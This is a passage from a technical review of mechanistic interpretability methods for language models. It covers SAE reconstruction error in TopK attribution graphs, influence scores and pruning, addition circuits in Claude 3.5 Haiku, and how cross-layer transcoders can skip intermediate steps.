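Li tested whether accurately predicting the next layer's activations helps predict what the model will do. The test used the main pair and prompts such as "The author near the cabinets", after which the model should prefer "is" to "are". Li measured the logit of the correct verb minus that of the incorrect one. Li scaled each of the 16 active features at the last position, wrote the predicted activations into layer 4, ran the rest of the model, and compared the resulting change in the logit difference with the true change. Excluding interventions with very small effects left 4,893 cases.

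| Activations written into layer 4 | Mean error in the logit difference |
|---|---|
| standard graph | 0.146 |
| standard graph plus randomly chosen new features | 0.185 |
| no change | 0.237 |
| exact activations | 0.269 |
| margin graph | 0.285 |

The margin graph's error was almost twice the standard graph's and larger than the error from predicting no effect. The margin graph was more accurate than the standard graph in only 22 percent of cases. Using the exact activations gave nearly as large an error, so the margin graph's mistakes about the activations cannot be the main problem.

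The SAE's error ε explains this. The model's vector x is the sum of the SAE's reconstruction x̂ and ε, and it changes smoothly under an intervention. When one TopK feature replaces another, x̂ jumps, so ε must jump the other way to keep x smooth. Li's test updated the activations but kept the old error, so nothing cancelled the jump in x̂.

In the example with four features, suppose the decoder vectors of Q and R are perpendicular and have length 1. Replacing 3 units of Q with 2.9 units of R moves the reconstruction by √(3² + 2.9²) ≈ 4.2, even if x has hardly moved. In the public TopK pairs, the change decoded from the entering and leaving features alone was typically 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the whole change in x. The standard graph does better because it leaves out both the jump and the change in reconstruction error that would cancel it. When Li added only the margin graph's entering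 features to the standard graph's prediction, the prediction error rose from 0.146 to 0.247.

The exact activations and the updated error together give exactly the right model output, because they sum to the true x. But an attribution graph between features doesn't predict the new error, which also makes predictions that pass through a second layer inaccurate. The margin graph is therefore better for predicting which features will be active, while the standard graph is better for predicting the output as long as the error stays fixed.

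This evidence comes from one pair of SAEs and one task. Li planned a second task, in which the model repeats part of a sequence, but dropped it because Pythia-70M succeeded on too few prompts. Ameisen and colleagues' local replacement model might have a similar problem, since its errors are constants and its JumpReLU features jump when they cross their thresholds. Li did not measure JumpReLU features or transcoders, so the size of any such effect is unknown.

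### Larger interventions and the cost of running the model

The margin graph also becomes less accurate when an intervention removes several features at once. The predicted change is then the sum of the changes for the separate features, and the larger it is, the more the curvature of the block matters. On the main pair, the median relative errors were:

| Features removed together | Standard graph | Margin graph | Integrated gradients with a new selection, five points |
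|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.685 | 0.347 | 0.0004 |
| 4 | 0.613 | 0.425 | 0.0011 |
| 8 | 0.578 | 0.498 | 0.0034 |
| 16 | 0.631 | 0.670 | 0.124 |

The margin graph does worse than the standard graph when 16 features are removed, which is every active feature at a position in these SAEs. In Li's SAEs, which have 32 active features at each position, the margin graph still did better after 16 were removed (0.458 against 0.551). Integrated gradients with a new selection stayed far more accurate than either graph, and using ten points instead of five reduced its error for 16 features on the main pair to 0.019.

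At this scale, rerunning the transformer block for each intervention was faster than using either graph on an NVIDIA A100 graphics processor. For 48 interventions at one position, rerunning the block took 2.93 milliseconds in total and gave exact answers, while building the margin graph and predicting the effects took 10.3 milliseconds. The standard graph took about as long as the margin graph, and recomputation was still faster than both at 768 interventions, the largest number Li timed. On an Apple M4 processor, the margin graph became faster than recomputation at 192 interventions. Li therefore advises anyone who needs only the changed activations to recompute them.

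The direct search is practical for suppression between neighbouring layers of a small model, since a program can ablate each active feature in turn and record which features switch on. The timings are for one block of a 70-million-parameter model, one position at a time. In a model like Claude 3.5 Haiku, the suppressor may be many layers and tokens away from the feature it suppresses, so each ablation requires running all the layers in between and computing the pre-activations of millions of features.

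## Chains of edges and the effects they add up

Much of the influence in an attribution graph passes through intermediate features. A suppressor many layers before its target, for example, usually acts on it this way. No single edge represents this indirect influence, so a researcher has to follow chains of edges and decide how to add up their effects.

### Why a sum takes two steps

Some chains exist because a single step could not do the computation, as in the earlier example of a feature for digits that add up to 5. If each of its inputs depends on only one of the digits, the feature's pre-activation for the digits x and y is

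h(x, y) = u(x) + v(y) + b

where u(x) is everything the first digit contributes, v(y) is everything the second contributes, and b is a constant. Since h(1, 4) + h(2, 3) = h(1, 3) + h(2, 4), a feature that is active on both correct pairs, 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, must also be active on a wrong one. Ameisen and colleagues call this the parallelogram constraint. JumpReLU features obey it as well, since two numbers that are both above a threshold cannot have the same sum as two numbers that are both at or below it. TopK features need not obey it, because their cutoff changes from one input to the next.

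The constraint allows a feature for "the sum is at least 92", which only has to add the two numbers and compare the result with a threshold. It rules out a one-step feature for "the sum is about 92". If such a feature were active on 30 + 62 and 62 + 30, it would also have to be active on 30 + 30 or 62 + 62.

Intermediate features remove the obstacle. Let

p = ReLU([x = 1] + [y = 4] − 1),  q = ReLU([x = 2] + [y = 3] − 1)

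where each bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The feature p is active only on 1 + 4, and q only on 2 + 3. A later feature that adds p and q is therefore active on both correct pairs and on neither of the wrong ones. This works only because of the two ReLUs. Without them, p + q would again be a function of x plus a function of y.

### From 36 + 59 to 95

Ameisen and colleagues found intermediate features of this kind when they gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "calc: 36+59=". They identified the features by plotting each one's activation on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, which was more reliable than reading samples of text. From text alone, they had thought that a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 was a feature for sums ending in 5. That mistake would have merged two steps of the chain into one.

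In the graph, some features on the two numbers represent their last digits, and others represent their values exactly or roughly. At the equals sign, this information reaches what Ameisen and colleagues call lookup-table features, each of which is active for a particular combination of inputs, like an entry in a printed addition table. Two of the paths are easy to follow:

- The last digits 6 and 9 activate the lookup feature for that pair of endings, which activates features for sums ending in 5.
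- The rough sizes of the two numbers activate less precise lookup features, which activate features for sums of about 92.

A third path has intermediate precision. The features for "ends in 5" and "about 92" together activate a feature for sums ending in 95, which promotes the answer. Almost no feature represents the full answer until the last few layers. The chains also have shortcuts. For example, the lookup feature for 6 and 9 directly promotes every output that ends in 5.

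The researchers tested the graph by setting groups of similar features to the negative of their original activations. Doing this to the last-digit features of either number suppressed the lookup feature, the "ends in 5" features and the "ends in 95" feature, but left the "about 92" features mostly intact. Inhibiting the rough-size features suppressed the path for the approximate sum and left the last-digit path alone. Because attention was frozen, the first link in each chain was almost certain to respond as predicted, so the features two or three links further on provide better evidence.

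The changes in the answer are harder to interpret. Inhibiting the feature for the ending 6 made the model confidently answer 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 and kept the tens digit. But inhibiting the feature for the ending 9 gave 91, when the same reasoning would give 92. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into such numbers. Inhibiting the lookup feature for 6 and 9 spread the answer over a range of about five numbers, which is consistent with the model still having the approximate sum but not the last digit.

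### Adding up every chain

The addition graph is small enough to read because the researchers selected and grouped its features. In an unpruned graph, the number of chains between a token and the output can be enormous, and many chains share edges. Measuring their total effect requires a rule for combining them.

*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) discusses two such rules. One, from Abnar and Zuidema, combines attention weights across layers by treating each weight as the capacity of a pipe and computing the largest possible flow. This rule scores a path by its narrowest pipe, so it measures how much could pass through, not how much does. It also requires capacities that are never negative. *Through the Looking Glass* argues that no special rule is necessary for contributions that can be positive or negative and are locally linear, because the effects of different chains add up even when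 the chains share edges.

A chain's effect is the product of the derivatives along it. In the small network from the earlier sections, the effects of the direct route and the chain through m add up to the total derivative of 2.5. Each edge must measure only a direct effect, so Marks and colleagues subtract the indirect part from their edges.

To find the important chains, Dunefsky and colleagues start from the target, compute every possible extension of the current chains, keep the N with the largest contributions, and repeat. They then merge the chains into a graph, in which a node's score is the summed contributions of all distinct chains that begin at that node. This prevents double counting, but the search can miss a source whose influence is divided among many weak chains, none of which ranks in the top N.

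Ameisen and colleagues avoid the search by adding up all chains at once. Their influence score takes four steps:

1. Replace each edge weight with its absolute value.
2. Divide the weights of the edges into each node by their sum, so that every node's inputs sum to one.
3. Put the results in a matrix A, with one row for each target and one column for each source.
4. Compute B = A + A² + A³ + …

The entry of A² for a given source and target sums the products of weights over all chains of two edges between them, A³ does the same for three edges, and so on. B therefore contains the summed strength of all chains. Because the graph has no cycles, no chain can visit more nodes than the graph contains, and after some power L all higher powers of A are zero. Multiplying I + A + … + A^L by I − A, where I is the identity matrix, leaves only I, so

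B = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

A program can compute this without listing the chains. *SCAN* (2026), a method for editing what a model knows, uses the same closed form to prune its graphs. It assumes that A has a norm below one, which guarantees that an infinite series converges, but this assumption is unnecessary for a graph without cycles.

In the small network, m has only one input, a, so the edge from a to m gets a normalized weight of 1. The target t has an edge of weight 1 from a and one of weight 2 from m, which normalize to 1/3 and 2/3. The feature n is inactive and has no node.

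| Source and target | A | A² | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| a to m | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| m to t | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| a to t | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |

The source a scores 1 because every chain that leads into t starts there. The score is a share, while the other measures of influence are in units of t's pre-activation:

| Influence on t | a | m |
|---|---|---|
| direct edge | 1 | 2 |
| first-order total effect | 5 | 2 |
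| influence score | 1 | 2/3 |
| actual fall in t after removal | 6 | 2 |

For m, the score is exactly right, since removing m takes away 2 of t's 3 units. For a, a share of 1 would mean all 3 units, while the first-order estimate is 5 and the true fall is 6. Normalization makes the score lower than the first-order estimate. The edge from a to m has weight 2, but m's activation is only 1 because m has a bias of −1. Dividing by the sum of the inputs credits a with all of m's activation and no more, which is also what m loses when a goes to zero. The score is therefore correct for the chain through m, where the first-order estimate is twice the true effect. The remaining gap between 3 and 6 comes entirely from n.

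### What the influence score leaves out

Taking absolute values discards the difference between promotion and suppression. On the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", features related to basketball have positive edges to the "basketball" logit and negative edges to the "football" logit. The positive and negative edges count equally as influence, though each logit's share is weighted by its probability.

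Chains can no longer cancel when edges are replaced by their absolute values. Suppose a source s = 1 activates two features, p = s and q = s, and that t = p − q + c, where c = 0.5 comes from another source. Removing s doesn't change t, because its two effects cancel, while removing c takes t to zero. But the absolute inputs to t are 1, 1 and 0.5, so s gets a score of 0.8 and c gets 0.2. Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative edges to zero instead, but this would still rank s above c, by 2/3 to 1/3.

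Dividing by the signed sum would rank s and c correctly, but it becomes unstable when a node's inputs nearly cancel. Inputs of 1 and −0.99 would become 100 and −99, and multiplying such numbers along a chain could make a minor feature look very important. Similarly, one feature in the bracket example of Ge and colleagues contributed 314 percent of another's activation.

The scores also don't show the effects of thresholds. In the earlier conjunction, ReLU(a + b − 1) with a = b = 1, each input has half of the total edge weight, so each scores 1/2. The inputs get the same scores in the redundant pair, t = a + b − r with r = ReLU(a + b − 1), where a has a direct share of 1/3 and another 1/6 through r. Yet removing a alone eliminates the conjunction's output and leaves the redundant pair's output unchanged. Only an intervention can distinguish the two cases.

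Inactive features such as n always score zero, even if a researcher adds them to the graph by hand, because their outgoing edges have zero weight.

These flaws matter less if people use the score only to choose which parts of a graph to look at. Ameisen and colleagues use it mainly for this, after finding that it predicts the effects of ablations better than direct edges do.

### Pruning by influence

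Pruning first scores each node by its influence on the output, which is the average of its entries in B for the logits, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. (The printed pseudocode multiplies B, instead of its transpose, by the probabilities, so a literal implementation gives every node a score of zero.) The program keeps the highest-scoring nodes until they account for 80 percent of the total score. It then normalizes the remaining graph again, scores each edge as its normalized weight times the influence of its target, and keeps the highest-scoring edges that make up 98 percent of the total edge score.

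Ameisen and colleagues call these thresholds arbitrary. They chose them by hand to keep the important paths while making graphs small enough to read. Pruning reduces the number of edges far more than the number of nodes, typically by a factor of about 500. For one acronym prompt, they give the results of several node thresholds:

| Node threshold | Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
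| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

The completeness score here counts pruned nodes as errors. Pruning the graph from 236 nodes to 55 removes more than three quarters of them but lowers completeness by only 0.17. Pruning further to 27 nodes lowers it by another 0.12.

All the nodes along a chain get credit for the same influence, so their scores overlap, and the nodes kept at a threshold of 80 percent do not necessarily carry 80 percent of the influence. In the small network the scores sum to 5/3, of which a has 60 percent and m has 40. The printed rule keeps nodes as long as the running total is at most 80 percent, so it would keep a and drop m. When the program normalizes again, the edge from a to t gets a weight of 1, and a appears to act on t only directly. A single node at the boundary makes little difference in a graph with hundreds of nodes, but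 the program renormalizes the remaining inputs of every target that loses some, so the edge scores in the second step overstate those inputs.

Other tools use similar thresholds. Hanna and colleagues' *circuit-tracer* lets users set both, and their example keeps 80 percent of node influence and 95 percent of edge influence. *DifFRACT* applies the 80 and 98 percent thresholds to image generators. For FLUX.1[dev], pruning raised the median share of the target's value left unexplained by the graph from 20.3 to 24.3 percent, so most of the unexplained share was there before pruning. For SD3.5-medium, the median fell slightly, from 42.6 to 41.1 percent. This can happen because contributions can be positive or negative, so removing some of them can bring the sum closer to the true value.

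The choice of thresholds affects which edges the explanation includes. In *CIRCUS*, Parekh (2026) pruned the same graphs with nine combinations of node and edge thresholds. On average, two of the resulting circuits shared only about a third of their combined edges, in both Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. This overstates how much circuits differ under ordinary settings, because Parekh deliberately paired strict node thresholds with loose edge thresholds and vice versa. With ordinary settings, the smaller circuit is often just part of the larger one.

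Parekh recommends keeping only the edges that survive all nine prunings. This core was about 40 times smaller than the union of the nine circuits, yet on Gemma-2-2B it contained 81 percent of the full graph's absolute edge weight. In a test on 20 prompts, Parekh gave the core's nodes the values they had on a prompt with a different answer. This moved the output 57 percent as far towards that answer as doing the same to every node in the union, and much further than changing an equal number of other nodes with similar influence. The test supports the choice of nodes, but it doesn't show that the core's edges form complete chains, since a few very strong edges can make up most of the weight without connecting the prompt to the output.

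### Pruning during the backward pass

Ge and colleagues prune nodes during the backward pass, using a method they call hierarchical attribution. It stops the derivative at each node whose score is below a threshold. A node's score is its activation times the derivative of the output with respect to that activation. This derivative sums the signed effects of all chains from the node to the output. The usual procedure computes every score before it removes any node.

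In the small network, a scores 5 and m scores 2. With a threshold of 3, the usual procedure removes m and keeps a, although 4 of a's 5 points come from the chain through m. The remaining graph has only the direct edge from a to t, which is worth 1. Hierarchical attribution reaches m first and removes it. This lowers a's score to 1, so it removes a as well. With a threshold of 1.5, both procedures keep both nodes.

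In Ge and colleagues' tests, hierarchical attribution had a consistent advantage across 30 thresholds. This makes sense, since the method doesn't keep nodes at the start of a chain whose later links have been removed. But an early mistake does more harm, because removing a mediator whose score happens to be low also reduces the credit given to everything that acts through it. The rule as printed also removes any node with a negative score, so features that suppress the output disappear even if their effect is strong.

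### Where a chain breaks

Pruning removes some links from the graph. Others are missing from the start because the transcoder never learned the feature. Ameisen and colleagues call the result "chain-breaking" and describe the risk for amplification chains, in which similar features in successive layers activate one another. If one of these features is missing, the trace ends at an error node.

If the small network's transcoder lacked m, the error node in its place would have an influence score of 2/3, and a's score would fall from 1 to 1/3. If pruning removed m instead, renormalization would keep a's score at 1. A low score may therefore mean either that a source is unimportant or that the transcoder lacks a feature the source acts through. Large error nodes between the source and the output suggest the second possibility.

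The parallelogram constraint can also reveal a missing step in the addition circuit. No feature could compute the ending of a sum from single-digit features alone, so if a graph showed the feature for sums ending in 5 with inputs only from those features and from errors, a researcher would know that a step was missing. Few other tasks are understood well enough for such a proof.

### A chain through two blocks

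Even when no feature is missing, predicting a change one layer at a time can fail. Li tested this on TopK SAEs at layers 3, 4 and 5 of Pythia-70M. Each intervention scaled a feature at layer 3, and Li ran 24,576 interventions at each of three strengths, then predicted the activations at layer 5 in several ways. For some predictions, Li estimated how the features at layer 4 would change, decoded this into a change in the residual stream, and passed it through the next transformer block. The other methods did not convert the residual stream at layer 4 into features.

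| What passes through layer 4 | Median relative error at layer 5 |
|---|---|
| decoded features, predicted by the standard graph | 0.884 |
| decoded features, predicted by the margin graph | 0.999 |
| decoded features, computed exactly | 0.996 |
| residual stream, predicted by one derivative through both blocks | 0.053 |
| residual stream, computed exactly | 0.029 |

Predicting no change gives an error of 1, so the chains through decoded features were almost useless. Better predictions at layer 4 would not help. The margin graph, which reselects the active features after the intervention, did slightly worse than the standard graph, and exact activations did no better than the margin graph.

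As in Li's verb agreement test, the prediction leaves out the change in the SAE's error. The true change in the stream at layer 4 is Δx = Δx̂ + Δε, but the decoded chain passes on only Δx̂. The pre-activations at layer 5 therefore lack the term

E₃J₂Δε

where J₂ is the derivative of the second block and E₃ is the encoder of the SAE at layer 5. The missing part can be larger than the change itself. In the public TopK SAEs, when an intervention changed which features were active, the decoded change was typically 1.41 to 1.82 times as long as the true one. The cosine of the angle between them was only 0.27 to 0.50, so they pointed in quite different directions. With a length of 1.6 and a cosine of 0.4, for example, Δε would be about 1.5 times as long as Δx. The next block would receive a change that is too large and mostly wrong.

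Li concludes that a prediction across several blocks should stay in the residual stream and use features only at its last layer. This gives an accurate total effect but doesn't show which features at layer 4 carried it, and chains are usually drawn to show that. Marks and colleagues' graphs offer a compromise because their error nodes have incoming edges. To first order, the chains through the active features and the error node add up to the derivative through both blocks. However, the part through the error node has no interpretation, and it may be most of the effect if Δε is as large as in Li's SAEs.

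Transcoders might do better on the same test. An SAE on the residual stream has to reconstruct everything that passes through a layer, including the source's own contribution. In a transcoder graph, that contribution stays in the stream and reaches later features directly. Only the MLPs' responses to it pass through decoded features. The local replacement model still holds the transcoders' errors constant, so each MLP along the way can add a mistake of the same kind.

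## Cross-layer transcoders and the loss of intermediate steps

Mistakes have fewer chances to build up in a graph with fewer steps. Ameisen and colleagues shorten their graphs with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), whose features read the residual stream at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The shorter graphs are easier to read, but a CLT can leave out steps that the model takes.

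### One feature in place of a chain

Let x_ℓ be the residual stream at layer ℓ and y_ℓ the output of that layer's MLP. The CLT computes

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = D_1→ℓ a_1 + D_2→ℓ a_2 + … + D_ℓ→ℓ a_ℓ

where E_ℓ is the encoder matrix, a_ℓ contains the activations of the features at layer ℓ, and D_k→ℓ contains the decoder vectors with which the features at layer k write to layer ℓ. The result ŷ_ℓ approximates y_ℓ. A per-layer transcoder has only the last term. Training adjusts all layers together to minimize

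loss = Σ_ℓ ‖ŷ_ℓ − y_ℓ‖² + λ Σ_i tanh(β × ‖d_i‖ × a_i)

The first sum is the reconstruction error over all layers. The second is a sparsity penalty over all features, in which d_i is the concatenation of all the decoder vectors of feature i. The constants λ and β set the strength and shape of the penalty.

An edge from such a feature uses the same stop-gradient formula as before, but sums everything the feature writes between its own layer and the target's. Suppose a model uses a chain of features to double a signal at each of two layers. Feature f₁ in layer 1 has an activation of 1 and writes 1 unit of the signal. Feature f₂ in layer 2 reads 1 unit and writes 1 more, and feature f₃ in layer 3 reads 2 units and writes 2 more. A target in layer 4 then reads 4 units.

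In a per-layer graph, f₁ influences the target directly, through f₂, through f₃, and through both, and each of these four routes contributes 1. A CLT can produce the same total effect with a single feature that writes 1, 1 and 2 units to the three layers, which gives one direct edge of 4. The total effect is 4 in both graphs, but the direct effect rises from 1 to 4 because the CLT graph has no nodes for f₂ and f₃.

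Such chains are useful because the residual stream in many models grows exponentially from layer to layer, as Ameisen and colleagues note. Normalization divides by the stream's size, so the model has to keep amplifying old information for later layers to read it.

### Shorter paths and fewer errors

Ameisen and colleagues measured the average path length from the tokens to the output for an analogy between capitals and countries. It was 2.3 with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders, each with 10 million features. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph has a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The CLT graph replaces them all with features in layer 1, so a single missing feature is less likely to break the trace.

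Shorter paths also lose less influence to error nodes. On the "Examiner interviews" prompt, the replacement score was only 0.37 for per-layer transcoders but 0.61 for the CLT. Completeness was almost the same (0.80 against 0.78), so most of the difference seems to come from the number of steps. If each step loses a fifth of the influence, 2.3 steps preserve about 60 percent of it and 3.7 steps about 44 percent. But this means a CLT can also raise its replacement score by skipping steps that the model does take.

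Other groups have found smaller advantages. In a replication by researchers from five organizations, Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and their co-authors report that CLTs had better replacement scores than per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, even with equal numbers of parameters, but that per-layer transcoders were not dramatically worse. They say it is an open question what the cross-layer connections correspond to in the underlying model. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that the two kinds of transcoder replaced an image model's MLPs about equally well.

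The extra decoders make training take much more compute. For the same number of features, a CLT has about L/2 times as many decoder parameters as per-layer transcoders, where L is the number of layers in the model. For a model with 36 layers, that is about 18 times as many. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a CLT with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours to train on one H100 GPU, and one with 5 million features for the 9B model about 3,844 hours. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, trained about a million features for Llama-3.2-1B in 17 hours on eight H100s. Although each CLT feature takes more compute to train, Ameisen and colleagues found CLTs at least as good as per-layer transcoders for the same total training compute, because CLTs need fewer features.

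### Copenhagen and Denmark

In the per-layer graph for the Copenhagen prompt, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforce each other from layer to layer. The CLT graph cannot show this reinforcement because its layer 1 features have already written their contributions to all the later layers.

Ameisen and colleagues call the CLT unfaithful here to the extent that the model itself works this way. The difference would matter if someone removed the Denmark signal in a middle layer. The per-layer graph would then predict weaker Copenhagen features in later layers, while the CLT's layer 1 features would contribute as before.

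### A shortcut that matches every layer

A CLT can match an intermediate result without using it in later steps. Training therefore doesn't necessarily prevent the loss of intermediate steps, even though the CLT has to match the output of every MLP, including those in the middle of a chain.

Take three inputs a, b and c, each either 0 or 1 and each with its own direction in the residual stream. A model with two MLPs computes

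m = ReLU(a + b − 1) in the first,  r = ReLU(m + c − 1) in the second

and its output depends on r. The inputs a and b can affect r only through m. A faithful CLT would have one feature in each layer, the first computing m and the second computing r from m and c. But a CLT could also have two features in the first layer and none in the second:

p = ReLU(a + b − c − 1), which writes m

q = ReLU(a + b + c − 2), which writes both m and r

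| Inputs a, b, c | True m | True r | p | q | CLT's m (p + q) | CLT's r (q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| any other | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The reconstruction is perfect on all eight input combinations. When all three inputs are 1, the graph runs from the inputs to q and from q to the output, with no mediator. The graph also has no error nodes, so its completeness and replacement scores are both 1.

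The model and the CLT nevertheless work differently. Setting m to 0 after the first MLP changes the model's r from 1 to 0, but in the CLT, q has already read the inputs and still writes r = 1. The two also give different results on inputs outside the original eight, such as a = b = 0 and c = 2, where the model gives r = 1 and the CLT gives r = 0.

The sparsity penalty is lower for the shortcut. If β is 1 and every decoder vector has length 1, the faithful CLT has two active features when all three inputs are 1, and its penalty is 2 × tanh(1) ≈ 1.52. The shortcut has only q active, whose joined decoder vector has length √2, so its penalty is tanh(√2) ≈ 0.89. The two penalties are equal on every other input. More generally, N features that each write to one layer have decoder lengths that sum to N, while one feature that writes to N layers has a joined decoder vector of length √N. TopK has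 no such penalty, and it doesn't limit how many decoder vectors an active feature uses.

### Shortcuts in trained CLTs

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows that training does produce such shortcuts. The researchers built a two-layer network by hand to compute (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The first layer computes the parts of the two XORs, and the second combines them. The trained CLT matched both layers' outputs perfectly without activating any second-layer feature. Its first-layer features formed a lookup table, with one feature for each of the four input combinations that make the expression true. In a per-layer transcoder trained on the same network, the second-layer features read only the intermediate results, as the real second layer does.

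This network has 16 possible inputs, so a lookup table for it is small. Language has far more combinations, which may force a CLT to keep more of the intermediate steps. The researchers' evidence from language models is preliminary. In GPT-2 small, their CLT often had more than three times as many active features in layer 0 as in later layers, while jointly trained per-layer transcoders had similar numbers across layers. In Gemma-2-2B, nearly all the direct contributions to the top token came from layers 0 and 1 of the CLT, but from all depths of the per-layer transcoders.

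Other CLTs distribute their features differently. In the joint replication, Lindsey and colleagues saw the number of active features generally rise with depth, then drop sharply in the last few layers. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a CLT for Qwen3-8B-Base that selects 360 features per token jointly across all 36 layers. Most of the layers from 10 to 22 received 12 to 14 features each, in line with how hard they were to reconstruct. But layer 3 received 13.8, more than its difficulty would suggest, and the last layer received only 0.90. Zhuo and colleagues attribute both departures to the ability of early features to write to later layers with little extra overhead. This supports the argument about incentives but also shows that CLTs need not move most of their features to the first layers.

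The two kinds of transcoder can also lead to different explanations of the same behaviour. When Gemma-2-2B recites the MIT software license, it predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". In the per-layer graph, features for forms of "sell" combine with features for present-tense verbs in lists, which suggests that general grammar contributes to the recitation. In the CLT graph, the features that promote "sell" connect mainly to layers 0 and 1, which suggests pure memorization. The researchers found no counterpart to the verb features in the CLT, although the verb features were active on 11 of 20 new prompts with lists of verbs and on none of 20 controls. Steering against them changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling", so the model responds to this direction. The true circuit is still unknown, and the per-layer transcoders may have added a step that the model doesn't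 use.

A behaviour with a known mechanism allows a better comparison. In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, Goodfire trained a CLT with 49,152 features per layer on GPT-2 small and gave the model the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Hanna, Liu and Variengien had already identified MLP neurons that promote years after the given one and suppress years before it.

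The CLT recovered relevant features without the targeted experiments of that earlier work. Many were active just before larger numbers in a sequence, and one responded to a date in Roman numerals. But the features matched the known mechanism only loosely. The feature that contributed most to "18" strongly promoted years above 60 whatever the input, so it would promote 62 even after 90. Another contributed only for input years from 6 to 14, and a third only for 11. One influential feature promoted small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires.

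The narrow features look like entries in a lookup table, as expected from the argument about shortcuts. But Goodfire selected them using a single prompt with the year 1711, which favors features specific to 11, and did not train per-layer transcoders for comparison. Lookup tables can also have causes other than shortcuts. Lindsey and colleagues point out that models seem to represent numbers along a helix, while attribution graphs for addition show lookup-table features. They attribute this difference to sparse training in general, which preserves information but not geometry.

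### Looking for a skipped step

Interventions can reveal a skipped step, but the usual ones may not. Suppose all three inputs in the small model are 1, and an experimenter removes q by subtracting its decoder vectors from the MLP outputs as the model runs. The first subtraction sets m to 0. This causes the second MLP to lower r to 0, and the second subtraction then takes r to −1, so the effect of q on r is counted twice.

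Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching. They choose a range of layers, calculate the altered MLP outputs from the original run, hold them fixed, and let the model recompute only the later layers. If the range covers both MLPs, r becomes 1 − 1 = 0, as the CLT predicts, but it would do so whatever the second MLP computed, because that MLP's output is fixed. If the range covers only the first MLP, the second recomputes r as 0, whereas q's remaining contribution implies that r should stay at 1. The range therefore has to end before the suspected step.

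This test can show that one layer depends on another, but not that the step between them has a separate meaning. The chain that doubles a signal would also fail it, even though merging that chain's features loses little that a reader would want to know. Broader tests do not clearly favor either kind of transcoder. In Ameisen and colleagues' perturbation experiments, CLTs and per-layer transcoders predicted the direction of changes about equally well.

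Researchers can also build both graphs and compare them, which *circuit-tracer* now supports. A per-layer transcoder needs at least one second-layer feature to reproduce r, but this feature might not read m. The residual stream still contains a and b, so the feature could compute ReLU(a + b + c − 2) and match r on all eight inputs. The graph would then have a node for r but no edge from m to it.

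Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, demonstrates a related failure in a single layer. The layer computes the absolute value of each input, using two ReLUs per input. When one combination of three inputs made up 5 percent of the training data, the transcoder learned a feature for that combination, even though the layer treats the inputs separately. As with q, training favors the shortcut because one active feature replaces several. Olah argues that matching the true residual stream after every step limits how far a chain of transcoders can diverge from the model. This limit is weaker for a CLT, which can match a later layer without using the result of an earlier one.

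### Changing the training

Olah suggests penalizing differences between the Jacobians of the MLP and the transcoder, so that both respond the same way to small changes in their input. Computing full Jacobians would take a lot of compute, but comparing how the two respond to small changes in random directions gives the same penalty on average. In the absolute-value example, this removed the memorized feature but left some others slightly distorted. Olah does not expect a perfect match to be desirable in real models, because their neurons represent several features at once, which blurs the Jacobian. The idea would also apply to the small CLT above, since the second MLP responds to m and the CLT has no second-layer feature that does.

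A simpler change would be to add up the lengths of a feature's decoder vectors instead of joining them into one vector. In the small model, q's penalty would then be tanh(2) ≈ 0.96 instead of 0.89. This is still less than the faithful CLT's 1.52, because tanh levels off, so a second active feature adds more to the penalty than a longer decoder does. Another option is to limit how many layers a feature can write to. Lindsey and colleagues propose this to save computation, but it would also limit how many steps one feature can skip. The drawback is that it would split long amplification chains again.

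Sparsely connected CLTs limit which earlier features each feature can depend on. During training, a learned mask sets most of the virtual weights to zero, and the same connections remain for every prompt. In a first trial on Pythia-70M, reconstruction improved as the mask allowed more connections, but the error remained high even with all of them. Many features also stopped activating, as they did in ordinary training runs. With about a hundred connections per feature, many features and their connections made sense, but that is still too many connections for a person to follow easily.

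Penalizing the number of connections could favor the faithful circuit. In the small model, the faithful circuit's two features have two inputs each, or four connections in total, while p and q have three each, or six in total. But the trial did not restrict connections from the initial residual stream, so p and q would use no restricted connections and the faithful circuit would use one, from m to r. The penalty would again favor skipping the step.

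## Effects that pass through attention patterns and normalization

Per-layer and cross-layer transcoders replace only the MLPs. Graphs built from either kind treat attention patterns and normalization divisors as constants, so even with a better transcoder they would leave out any effect a feature has by changing them.

### What a head moves and where it looks

At a position q, an attention head adds the following to the residual stream:

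output_q = Σ_k α_qk W_OV x_k

Here x_k is the stream at position k, α_qk is the attention weight from q to k, and W_OV is the head's output-value matrix, which determines what the head reads and what it writes. The weights come from attention scores S through a softmax:

α_qk = exp(S_qk) / Σ_j exp(S_qj)

Each score depends on the streams at q and k through a separate query-key matrix. If an intervention changes the streams by Δx and the weights by Δα, the head's output changes by

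Σ_k α_qk W_OV Δx_k + Σ_k Δα_qk W_OV x_k + Σ_k Δα_qk W_OV Δx_k

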